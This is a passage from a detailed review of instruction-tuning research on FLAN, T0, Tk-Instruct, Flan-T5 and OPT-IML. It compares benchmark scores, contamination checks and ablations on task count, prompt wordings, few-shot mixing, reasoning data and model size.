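T5 scored close to chance on most of these datasets when given the same wordings. T0 scored higher on all eleven, but the gains varied widely. On StoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings for a short story, the score rose from chance to almost 95%. On the word sense task, it rose only from 50.2% to 57.2%. The large gain on CB is less reliable because each of its 56 items is worth almost 2 points, and the average over wordings was 70.1%, well below the median.

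Webson and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual and difficult tasks for language models. The collection includes logic puzzles and distinguishing true statements from common misconceptions. Because the boundaries between task types are fuzzy, a supposedly new task can resemble the training tasks. These 14 are a useful check because they have little in common with T0's training data.

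On 13 of the 14 tasks, at least one of the three versions of T0 beat all of the baseline models, which Google had trained only to predict text. Two of the three versions had trained on additional datasets. However, the best of three versions is more likely to beat the baselines than any one version chosen in advance.

### Where instructions did not help

FLAN did poorly on tasks that involve continuing a text. In HellaSwag, for example, the model reads the beginning of a passage and chooses the most plausible of four endings. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on seven commonsense reasoning and coreference datasets in this format, and it outperformed LaMDA-PT on only three. The average score fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande.

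The FLAN paper argues that training on instructions adds nothing when the task is to complete a sentence, because the base model has already trained on exactly this task and an instruction is "largely redundant".

T0 had the same weakness, so Webson and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the instructions from HellaSwag and Winogrande and running T0 again. Its median score on HellaSwag rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. On Winogrande it hardly changed, going from 60.46% to 62.15%.

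Although T0 was trained to follow instructions, it scored 24 points higher on HellaSwag without an instruction. This supports the idea that continuation tasks are different, but it also shows that the instruction was harmful rather than just "redundant".

FLAN also scored lower than its base model, LaMDA-PT, on ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a statement about a news article. LaMDA-PT scored 87.6% with a single example, while FLAN averaged 67.8% zero-shot. Wei and colleagues classify ReCoRD as a continuation task too, so the instructions, or the training on them, may have interfered with something the base model did well.

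The format can't be the whole explanation, though. StoryCloze also involves choosing the best continuation, and FLAN raised the score on it from 79.5% to 92.2%. It also doesn't explain Winogrande, where T0 stayed well behind GPT-3 even when T0's prompts had no instructions.

### Had the models seen the test questions before?

If a test question and its answer appear on a web page that the base model trained on, the model may have memorized the answer. Researchers call this contamination. FLAN was at particular risk because LaMDA-PT had trained on almost five times as much text as GPT-3.

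Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining text for sequences of about 13 words from each test item. They called an item clean if they found none, and compared FLAN's score on the clean items with its score on the whole dataset. If memorization had inflated the results, FLAN should have scored lower on the clean items.

| Dataset | Items | Clean items | Score on all items | Score on clean items |
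| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 277 | 183 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 425 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| French to English | 3,003 | 2,243 | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 1,000 | 21 | 42.9 | 38.1 |

For RTE, OpenbookQA and translation, the check is reassuring. There are hundreds of clean items or more, and the scores are nearly identical. (They differ from the averages above because the check used one template per dataset.)

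The comparison is too small to be useful for the first two rounds of ANLI, because with 14 clean items a single answer changes the score by 7 points. For these rounds, Wei and colleagues argue from where the overlaps occur. The premises come from Wikipedia, which was in the pretraining data, but more than 97% of the overlaps were in the premises, not the hypotheses. A model trained on a premise still has to work out whether a new sentence follows from it. This argument is plausible, and FLAN's gain on the third round, which has 718 clean items, doesn't depend on it.

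Some of the other scores in the contamination check are hard to interpret. FLAN scored 80.9% on PIQA in the main results but only 23.7% in the check, even though PIQA questions have two options and guessing would give 50%. Its score also fell from 56.4% to 28.5% on HellaSwag and from 67.8% to 4.6% on ReCoRD. The check must have used a different scoring method for these datasets, so its results are little help in judging the main ones. PIQA and ReCoRD are the two datasets that Wei and colleagues marked as possibly affected by contamination.

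Webson and colleagues searched for T0's test tasks in the web text that T5 had trained on. They found a third of the ANLI premises they searched for, but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. In RTE, about 5% of the hypotheses matched, mostly short factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". They also found matches for 9% of HellaSwag items, which could matter because the right ending appears on the same web page as the beginning. They did not find enough overlap elsewhere to cast doubt on T0's results.

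Both searches look for exact wording, so they would miss a paraphrase of a test question. They also can't rule out that a base model had seen the same type of task in other material.

### New abilities, or easier access to old ones?

Instruction tuning may raise a model's score by giving it a new ability, or only by making it better at recognising which task an instruction describes. FLAN's results allow a rough test, because Wei and colleagues also gave solved examples to LaMDA-PT, the base model for FLAN. If LaMDA-PT does as well with examples as FLAN does without them, it probably had the ability before instruction tuning.

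| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

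Translation and trivia fit the second explanation well. Over six translation directions, LaMDA-PT averaged 10.0 BLEU without examples and 31.7 with them, and FLAN averaged 31.0 without any. FLAN's training for this test contained no translation tasks, so the model is very unlikely to have learned Romanian from it. On TriviaQA, the scores of 55.1% and 55.0% are practically the same. Instruction tuning improved the model's scores about as much as a handful of examples would have, and users no longer had to supply them.

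On ANLI, by contrast, examples didn't help LaMDA-PT at all, but FLAN scored 4 to 8 points higher than LaMDA-PT had without them. This might suggest that FLAN had learned something about inference from its other tasks, but the SNLI result is evidence against this, since LaMDA-PT scored 54.7% with examples and FLAN only 43.0% without.

The test also used GPT-3's prompts, and LaMDA-PT could probably have scored higher with prompts designed for it. Wei and colleagues included as many examples as would fit, up to ten, without checking whether fewer would work better. This weakens the case for a new ability in NLI, because a better prompt might have closed the gap, much as Reynolds and McDonell's colon prompt did in translation. The conclusion about translation is unaffected, because LaMDA-PT had already shown that ability.

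FLAN still did better when it was given examples. On French translation, they raised its score only from 35.5 to 38.0 BLEU, compared with a gain of 27 points for LaMDA-PT. But they raised FLAN's score from 43.0% to 62.3% on SNLI, and from 18.6% to 27.2% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On these two datasets, the model could do a good deal more than it did with the instruction alone.

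Another experiment in the FLAN paper avoids the problem of badly chosen prompts by using prompt tuning, which learns the prompt from labelled examples. Training adjusts a short series of numbers placed before the input, here ten token positions long, while the model's weights stay fixed. Wei and colleagues did this for both LaMDA-PT and FLAN on eight datasets, again keeping related tasks out of FLAN's instruction tuning.

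| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, 32 examples | FLAN, 32 examples | LaMDA-PT, full dataset | FLAN, full dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE (NLI) | 52.4 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 91.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 55.5 | 77.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 |
| WiC (word sense) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 74.0 |
| WSC (coreference) | 65.4 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 86.5 |

With a prompt tuned on the full dataset, LaMDA-PT reached 82.0% on RTE, above FLAN's zero-shot average of 78.3%. So a base model with a tuned prompt could do this task about as well as FLAN did from an instruction. But when both models had tuned prompts, FLAN scored higher on all eight datasets. On the word sense task, tuning on thousands of examples barely lifted LaMDA-PT above chance, while FLAN reached 74.0%.

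A misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain this difference, since the program had adjusted the prompt specifically to produce the right answers. Training on other tasks seems to have changed what the model could do, or at least what it could do with a ten-position prompt. An untuned model may be harder to steer with such a prompt, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a lack of ability.

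## What made the training work better: more tasks, more examples, more wordings or reasoning data?

FLAN and T0 were trained on dozens of datasets, with thousands of examples from most of them and about eight to ten wordings for each dataset. Because both models combined all of these factors, their published scores don't isolate the effect of each one. Researchers tested the factors separately through ablations, in which they trained the same base model again with one factor reduced or removed. They measured the effect mainly on tasks outside the training data.

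### More tasks

Wei and colleagues kept three of FLAN's task clusters for testing: NLI, commonsense reasoning, and questions the model must answer from memory. They trained on seven others, adding them one at a time, starting with those that had the most datasets. The average score on the test clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, which added almost nothing, and it had not levelled off by the seventh. The effect of each cluster may depend on which ones came before it, so the experiment doesn't show how they rank in usefulness.

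Adding a cluster adds both a new type of task and several more datasets. In a second experiment, the FLAN team kept the same seven types and changed only the number of datasets. Models trained on four datasets per cluster (or all of them, where a cluster had fewer) did almost 10% better on the test clusters than models trained on one, even though the test clusters contained types of task that were not in the training data.

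Webson and colleagues compared the three versions of T0, which they trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets. The median score rose at both steps on all five NLI datasets. However, the extra datasets were not chosen at random. The largest version trained on sentence completion, which the team had kept out of T0's training partly because it may be too similar to NLI. Some of the gain could come from this similarity rather than from the larger number of datasets.

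Super-NaturalInstructions allowed a much longer test. Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on random samples of their 757 English training tasks, and tested it on 119 tasks of other types. The score grew log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. With 128 tasks, the model scored 48.4 ROUGE-L. With all 757, which is about 2.6 doublings more, it scored 54.3. A line through these two points is

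score ≈ 48.4 + 2.3 × log₂(number of tasks / 128)

so a doubling is worth about 2.3 points. This kind of growth soon becomes expensive, because each doubling needs as many new tasks as all the previous ones together. The 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, while a T5 model of the same size that had trained on the test tasks' own data scored 74.3. If the larger model also gained 2.3 points per doubling, it would need about 30,000 tasks to close that gap, or nearly twenty times as many as the project's 88 contributors had written.

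A larger model is the other way to raise the score. T5-large has about 770 million parameters, roughly a quarter as many as T5-3B.

| Model | 128 training tasks | 757 training tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large | – | 48.0 |
| T5-3B | 48.4 | 54.3 |

A model trained on six times as many tasks did about as well as one four times its size. This trade could be attractive in practice, since developers pay for the tasks once, whereas a larger model costs more every time someone uses it. But increasing both worked better still, as the larger model scored more than 6 points higher than the smaller one when both were trained on all 757 tasks.

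### Up to 1,800 tasks

In October 2022, Google trained two new models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, on a much bigger collection. The collection combined the FLAN datasets, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and added data for dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. In a Google post titled *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and Roberts (2023) report that Flan-PaLM improved significantly on PaLM, its base model. The full paper of the same title, by Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), contains the ablations, which used T5 models because these are small enough to train many times.

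To test the effect of the number of tasks, Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection of 1,836. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which wasn't in the training data. MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks, and every model except the smallest did best with the whole collection.

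Every subset included the same eight question-answering and NLI tasks, so Longpre's team could also measure performance on tasks the model had trained on. Scores on these peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, although larger models peaked later and declined less. A developer who cares about only a few known tasks should stop adding others much sooner than one who wants a general model.

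Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) at Meta found a similar pattern in *OPT-IML*. They merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks and used them to fine-tune OPT, an open model similar to GPT-3. In ablations, they trained the 30-billion-parameter version on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the model improved on new tasks and did not get worse on familiar ones. This fits the observation that larger models lose less, since this OPT model was almost three times the size of the largest T5.

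All these trends come from base models of 2022 or earlier. A newer base model might need fewer tasks or gain less from each, and we can't determine which by extrapolating from these trends.

### Number or variety?

Super-NaturalInstructions has far more tasks than the other early collections but isn't the best of them by a wide margin, so the number of tasks isn't all that matters. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each collection separately, which removes the differences in size and architecture between the original models. They tested the resulting models on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than people.

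| Training collection | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| FLAN (2021) | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| P3 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Combined collection (2022) | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |

Super-NaturalInstructions came last on every test, although it has some 1,600 tasks and FLAN has 62 datasets. To measure what each source added to the combined collection, Longpre's team gave each an equal share of the training and then left out one at a time. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 85% of the tasks, but removing it lowered the MMLU score by only half a point, from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing FLAN lowered the score by 1.6 points, and removing the part of P3 that doesn't overlap with FLAN lowered it by 2.6.

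In the OPT experiments, a larger share of Super-NaturalInstructions in the training mix improved results on its own task types but hardly helped with types the model had not seen. Iyer and colleagues suspect that the collection's very specific format limits how well the training generalizes. Every task has the same layout, and many ask for an answer in a prescribed form, such as "1" or "2".

The same problem appears in the other direction. When Wang and colleagues tested T0 on their own tasks, it scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of an untuned T5. They suspect T0's training prompts were too different in style from their instructions. Neither team tested this explanation by rewriting one collection in the style of the other, but a model that does well on new tasks may still need them presented in a familiar way.

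The benefit of adding more types of task is less certain than that of adding more tasks. Iyer and colleagues increased the number of categories from 4 to 16, 64 and 93. On new tasks, zero-shot scores improved, but scores with five examples tended to fall. The first four categories already contained 673 tasks, so the model had little left to gain. FLAN improved steadily as its training clusters increased from one to seven, but it started with far fewer datasets, and the number of datasets grew along with the number of types.

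None of these experiments changed only the number of task types while holding the number of tasks constant, so they support the usual advice to make instruction data diverse less directly than they support adding tasks. The advice is still plausible, and Longpre and colleagues advise against expecting much from adding tasks beyond 1,800 without attention to their diversity and quality.

### More examples of each task

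Tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions have an average of 3,106 records each. Wang and colleagues varied how many of them the model trained on, and found that performance on new tasks stopped improving at 64 per task. Across 757 tasks, that is fewer than 50,000 records, not much more than the 30,000 that FLAN could take from a single dataset. They warn that using more records mainly lengthens training and may cause the model to overfit to the peculiarities of the training tasks.

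This result makes more sense if the model uses the examples mostly to learn how an instruction relates to an answer. It would be surprising if the model had to learn each task from scratch, because separate models trained in the usual way need thousands of examples. After 64 examples of a task, more would probably do little to improve the model's performance on other tasks, even if they would still improve its performance on that one.

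In the OPT experiments, Iyer and colleagues also varied *K*, the limit on how much a dataset's size can count. They tried eight limits from 128 to 16,384, and also trained without a limit. Every model with a limit did better on average than the one without. The exact value made little difference below 4,096, and 128 worked almost as well as 4,096, which they chose for the final models.

97% of the datasets reach a limit of 512, so nearly all of them come up equally often. The results were still about as good, which suggests that a dataset shouldn't get more training time just because it is large. This doesn't repeat the 64-record experiment, because the limit controls how often a dataset comes up rather than how many different records the model sees. But both results support spreading the training over many tasks.

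FLAN's limit of 3,000 was in the range that worked well for OPT. T0's limit of 500,000 would have had no effect in the OPT experiments, because Iyer's team kept at most 100,000 records from each dataset. T0 had far fewer datasets, so the OPT result may not apply to it, but T0's weighting was probably not the best available.

### More wordings

FLAN and T0 had opposite results on whether writing several templates per dataset helps. In the FLAN experiment on datasets per cluster, Wei and colleagues also compared 1, 4 and 10 templates per dataset. Extra templates had a very small effect with one dataset per cluster and none with four. This surprised the team, who had written ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them. They suggest that a model with 137 billion parameters may not overfit easily to a single task.

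Webson and colleagues trained T0 with one randomly chosen wording per dataset, then with an average of 5.7, and finally with the main model's 8.03. They recorded the median score on each test dataset and the spread between wordings, measured as the range of the middle half of the scores. A smaller spread means a user's choice of words matters less. The table also includes their comparison of 39, 49 and 55 datasets.

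| Change in the training data | Median score rose | Spread fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 to 5.7 wordings per dataset | 8 of 11 datasets | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 wordings per dataset | 9 of 11 datasets | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 to 49 datasets | 5 of 5 datasets | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 datasets | 5 of 5 datasets | 2 of 5 |

Training T0 on more datasets raised its scores but didn't reliably make it less sensitive to wording. On ANLI, some wordings produced low scores in every version of the model, so the gap between them and the other wordings widened as the others improved. Training on more wordings seemed to raise scores and make them vary less from one wording to another.

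However, the evidence that extra wordings helped is weaker than it looks. The wordings added in the second step included reversed templates, such as writing a question to fit an answer, which are different tasks rather than new wordings of the same task. Only the first step tested wording alone, and it improved the median on 8 of 11 datasets. If each dataset were equally likely to go up or down, at least 8 of the 11 would go up by chance about one time in nine. Even with a single wording per dataset, T0 was far better than the untuned T5.

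The T0 paper suggests that its results differ from FLAN's because its prompts, such as the one about the Quora administrator, were more varied in length and style, so each additional prompt may have taught the model more. Webson's team left this for future work, and the FLAN team didn't test its idea about overfitting either. FLAN was also twelve times as large as T0, and its result is an average over clusters, which could hide small gains that would show up in T0's counts. The two results may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

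Solved examples in the prompt reduced FLAN's dependence on wording more clearly than extra templates did. Wei and colleagues included up to 16 examples in the prompts during both training and testing, and the standard deviation of scores across templates fell in every task cluster. On CB, it fell from 14.7 points to 4.4, while the average score rose from 64.1% to 82.6%.

### Training with and without solved examples

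Most early projects trained their models for one kind of prompt, either with solved examples or without them. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using T5-3B. A model trained only on task definitions scored 45.0 when given a definition alone. A model trained on definitions with two examples scored 54.3 on prompts of that kind but 42.1 when given only a definition, so training with examples had made it slightly worse at working from the instruction.

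Longpre's team found that mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts in one training set improved performance on both, although they had expected a similar trade-off, especially for small models. Replacing as little as 5% of the zero-shot prompts with few-shot prompts raised zero-shot scores considerably, and including at least 10% zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. The best mixtures had between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts, so the exact proportion seems to matter little as long as both kinds are present. OpenAI had also mixed the two for InstructGPT but had not examined the effect.

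Longpre and colleagues removed four methods from the combined collection, one at a time, and the mixture was one of them. The model is again the 3-billion-parameter T5. "Practised tasks" are the eight tasks from the training data, and "reasoning tasks" are five datasets on which the model has to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Training data | Practised tasks, zero-shot | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Reasoning tasks, zero-shot | Reasoning tasks, few-shot |
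| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full recipe | 73.8 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |
| Without reasoning data | 73.3 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| Without balanced sources | 71.2 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |

Removing few-shot prompts from training lowered the few-shot MMLU score by almost 14 points, as expected. It also lowered the zero-shot score by 3 points, which is more interesting because those test prompts contain no examples. But the claim in the paper's abstract of better performance "in all settings" is too strong. Without few-shot prompts in training, the zero-shot score was 3 points higher on the reasoning tasks and 1.4 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard.

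### Reversed tasks

Longpre's team also used reversed templates, which they call input inversion. This is an easy way to add tasks when there are only a few dozen datasets, but it wasn't clear that it would still help in a collection that already had more than 1,800 tasks.

Adding reversed tasks improved zero-shot MMLU more than any other change in the table. Without them, the score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while performance on tasks the model had practised didn't change. The reduced collection did worse than P3 alone, which scored 46.1 and includes its own reversed templates. T0 had also improved on most datasets when its training included reversed templates. The scores alone can't explain why practice at writing questions should help a model answer them.

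### Reasoning data

A chain of thought is a written series of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. Chain-of-thought data trains the model to write these steps before the answer, whereas ordinary templated data trains it to answer straight away. One OPT training example asks how most people feel about a person they love, with five options. The stored answer first states that we care about people we love, then gives "care about" as the choice.

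Only nine of the datasets in Google's 2022 collection contained written reasoning, but when Longpre and colleagues left them out, scores on reasoning tasks fell by 7 points without examples in the prompt and by almost 10 with them. The BIG-Bench Hard results show that a small model needs this training before it can use chain-of-thought prompting.

| Training data | Answers directly, zero-shot | Writes reasoning first, zero-shot | Answers directly, few-shot | Writes reasoning first, few-shot |
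| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With reasoning data | 26.2 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Without reasoning data | 18.2 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 12.0 |

Without reasoning data in training, asking the model to write out its reasoning either made no difference or cut its score by more than half. After training on reasoning data, the model gained almost 8 points from writing out its reasoning when the prompt had no examples, but it still did better answering directly when the prompt included them.

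Reasoning data also seems to help when the model doesn't write out any reasoning, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In the ablation above, leaving it out lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 5 points. In the experiment with equal shares for each source, leaving it out lowered MMLU scores by only half a point, while the score on reasoning tasks dropped from 41.4 to 29.1.

Iyer and colleagues found that a very small amount of reasoning data is enough to improve performance. They made it 1%, 2% or 4% of the OPT mixture, replacing some of the Super-NaturalInstructions data. On two held-out reasoning datasets, ROUGE-L rose from 12.2 to 31.6. Performance also improved on unrelated tasks such as recognising stereotypes and completing word analogies. The 1% mixture gave the largest overall gain. With more reasoning data, performance began to fall on MMLU, dialogue and some other tasks, although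 summarisation continued to improve.

The jump from 12.2 to 31.6 overstates how much the model's reasoning improved. The stored answers include an explanation, so a model that gives only the answer scores very low even when it is right. Before the reasoning data, OPT scored 2.6 on these tasks with no examples and 21.3 with five. It evidently could write something like the stored explanations after seeing a few, so much of the gain may come from learning that an explanation was expected.

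### Balancing the sources

When developers merge several collections, the one with the most tasks can supply most of the training examples. Sampling datasets by size alone would draw 71% of OPT's training examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, 18% from P3 and 5% from FLAN. Because each collection has its own format, the model may overfit to the format of the largest one.

Iyer and colleagues tried ten mixtures and settled on one with 45% from P3, 25% from Super-NaturalInstructions and 20% from FLAN. The zero-shot score on FLAN tasks of unseen types rose from 79.2 to 88.8. But with five examples in the prompt, the score on reasoning tasks fell from 23.4 to 13.1, and the MMLU score fell from 35.3 to 33.2. The mixture with the most FLAN data didn't get the best FLAN score, so the collections must complement each other to some extent. The worst mixture was the one without the four smallest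 collections, even though they make up only a tenth of the final mixture.

Iyer's team also added some of OPT's pretraining text to the training mixture. Few-shot performance on new tasks improved as this text's share of the mixture rose to 10%, then declined. They used 5% in the final models.

Longpre and colleagues chose the weights for the Google collection by "practitioner's intuition", after narrowing the options with the experiment that left out one source at a time. They gave 46% to FLAN together with the new dialogue and programming data, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-NaturalInstructions. Without balancing, every score in the ablation table was lower, and zero-shot MMLU fell by almost 5 points.

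The chosen weights had a much smaller advantage over equal shares. They raised the MMLU score only from 47.3 to 48.1 and lowered the score on reasoning tasks from 41.4 to 40.1. Most of the benefit may therefore come from preventing one source from dominating, and the choice of exact weights may depend on which tasks the developers care about most.

### Why did similar recipes give different results?

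The Google and Meta projects used similar training data. By Longpre's estimate, about 94% of the OPT-IML tasks also appear in Google's collection, and both projects mixed prompts with and without examples. But Google's Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters outscored Meta's largest OPT-IML model, which has 175 billion, on MMLU, by 50.3 to 49.1 without examples in the prompt and by 52.4 to 47.1 with them.

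This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data, because the base models differ in architecture and pretraining. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the templates and the way of mixing prompt formats played a large part. Besides the instruction itself, their templates vary features such as whether the instruction comes before or after the solved examples, whether answer options are included, and what separates the examples. They saw repeated improvements as they added this variety, but ran no dedicated experiment to measure its effect.

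Reversed tasks may also explain why OPT-IML did worse. Longpre's team list input inversion among OPT-IML's methods, but Iyer and colleagues report that they went through the FLAN and P3 templates by hand and removed those that changed the original task, to keep the task categories clean. Their collection still included some question-writing tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, so the model had some practice of this kind. But removing reversed tasks lowered Flan-T5's zero-shot MMLU score by more than 8 points, and even part of that loss would have been enough to put OPT-IML behind.

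## Does instruction tuning help only large models?

FLAN and T0 both did better on new tasks than the base models they came from, but their results differ for smaller models. Wei and colleagues (FLAN) found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, while Sanh and colleagues (T0) found that it helped a model with 3 billion. Whether smaller models benefit matters because large models are expensive to run, which the FLAN paper lists among FLAN's limitations.

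### FLAN's size experiment

Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40 tasks and tested it on the three held-out clusters they had used in their experiment on the number of clusters.

Tuning substantially improved the two largest models on these new tasks but made the other three worse. A developer with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore have done better not to tune it, at least for tasks outside the training data.

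The experiment locates the turning point only roughly, because it included no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters. The training settings may also have affected the results. The paper gives one set for all its models, and settings that suit a model with 137 billion parameters may be poor for one with 422 million.

### Did the training tasks fill up the small models?

Wei and colleagues suggest that the small models ran out of capacity, the amount a model can learn, which depends largely on its number of parameters. Learning 40 tasks might use all of a small model's capacity and leave it worse at other tasks. A large model would have enough left to also learn the general skill of following instructions.

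The FLAN paper offers limited model capacity only as a potential explanation and does not test it. One test would be to train the 8-billion-parameter model on fewer tasks. If learning 40 tasks uses up its capacity, learning ten should hurt its performance on new tasks less.

Other projects varied the number of training tasks for small models, and their results suggest that adding tasks helps rather than hurts. Mishra and colleagues trained BART, with 140 million parameters, on random selections of their tasks and tested it on six others, one from each category. When BART received instructions, it got better at the new tasks as the number of training tasks rose. T5 with 3 billion parameters also did better on new tasks after training on 757 tasks than after training on 128. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, training on hundreds should have made a model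 less than half that size worse at new tasks.

Longpre and colleagues' experiments give the hypothesis some support, but only for very small models. Of their five T5 models, all but the smallest did best with the whole collection of 1,836 tasks. Capacity may well limit the smallest model, which has far fewer than 8 billion parameters.

Instruction tuning can evidently also make a model worse by interfering with something it already does well, even when the model has capacity to spare. FLAN itself, with 137 billion parameters, scored well below its base model on ReCoRD. Smaller models may be more vulnerable to this interference, and the size experiment can't show whether they got worse for this reason or because they lacked capacity.

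### T0 with 3 billion parameters

Sanh and colleagues trained a smaller T0 on the same 39 datasets as the main model. They don't report scores for an untuned T5 of that size, so the baseline in the table is the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and WSC tests coreference. All scores are medians over prompt wordings.

| Dataset | Guessing | Untuned T5, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
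| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| CB (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| RTE (NLI) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| WSC | 50.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 (NLI) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (NLI) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
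| Word sense | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

The small T0 beat an untuned base model almost four times its size by 7 to 36 points on the first five datasets. Its StoryCloze score is slightly above GPT-3's zero-shot 83.2%, although GPT-3 is nearly sixty times as large. The missing baseline, an untuned 3-billion-parameter T5, is unlikely to matter much, since it would have to be considerably better than the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 to cancel these gains.

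On the other six datasets, the small T0 scored within a point of the untuned model, and both were close to chance. The large T0 improved on all six. Tuning therefore helped at 3 billion parameters, but on only about half of the tests.

The larger T0 wasn't always better than the smaller one. The two tied on WSC, and the smaller one did better on WinoBias, a coreference test for gender stereotypes, averaging 78.2% over the test's four parts against 71.4% for the larger one. But on WinoGender, which poses a similar question about a pronoun as an NLI task, the larger one scored 84.2% and the smaller one 69.7%.

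### Results from the Natural Instructions projects

Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct from five sizes of T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters. Scores rose log-linearly with model size. Between 770 million and 11 billion parameters, doubling the size raised the score by about 3.6 points.

| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned? | ROUGE-L on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 11 billion | No | 30.2 |
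| GPT-3 | 175 billion | No | 45.0 |
| Tk-Instruct | 770 million | Yes | 48.0 |
| Tk-Instruct | 3 billion | Yes | 54.3 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | Yes | 62.0 |

The log-linear trend doesn't by itself show that tuning helps at every size. All the models on the curve are tuned, and larger base models usually do better anyway. The comparison with untuned models is more useful. Tk-Instruct with 770 million parameters scored almost 18 points more than an untuned T5 fourteen times its size, and 3 points more than GPT-3. (The GPT-3 score comes from a sample of 20 test items per task.)

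Model size still made a large difference with 757 training tasks. This contradicts *ZeroPrompt* (Xu and colleagues, 2022), which, according to Wang and colleagues, argued that model size has little effect once the number of training tasks is extremely large.

BART is the smallest model with detailed results, but the evidence from it is weaker. Mishra and colleagues report scores of 13 and 32 points for two BART models trained on the same tasks, the first without instructions and the second with them. The comparison shows that a model with 140 million parameters can use an instruction for a new task, but not how an untuned BART would have done, so it can't settle whether tuning helped.

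### Why did FLAN's small models get worse?

The number of training tasks can't explain the difference between FLAN and T0, because the small FLAN models were trained on about 40 tasks and the small T0 on 39 datasets.

Sanh and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of their prompts may have helped. However, an 11-billion-parameter T0 trained with one wording per dataset beat the untuned T5 on 10 of 11 datasets, scoring 79.2% on RTE compared with T5's 51.8%. Instruction tuning can therefore help a model close to FLAN's 8 billion parameters without several wordings per dataset. T0's single wordings may still have varied more across datasets than FLAN's did, and Sanh and colleagues did not repeat the test at 3 billion parameters.

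Small models don't need solved examples in the input to benefit from instruction tuning, though examples can raise their scores. The small T0 received none. Tk-Instruct normally receives two, but when Wang and colleagues trained and tested a 3-billion-parameter T5 with definitions alone, it still scored 45.0. The untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 30.2 even with two examples. BART scored 32 with its full instructions, which contain several examples, and 30 with a one-sentence command and a definition.

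The scoring method probably exaggerates some of the gains. With ROUGE-L, if the stored answer is "1" or "2", a model that writes a sentence scores almost nothing, while a model that has learned to write one of the two numbers will be right about half the time by guessing. Tuning can therefore raise the score without improving the model's judgement. On Wang and colleagues' tests, copying the answer from one of the solved examples scored 28.5, almost as much as the untuned T5.

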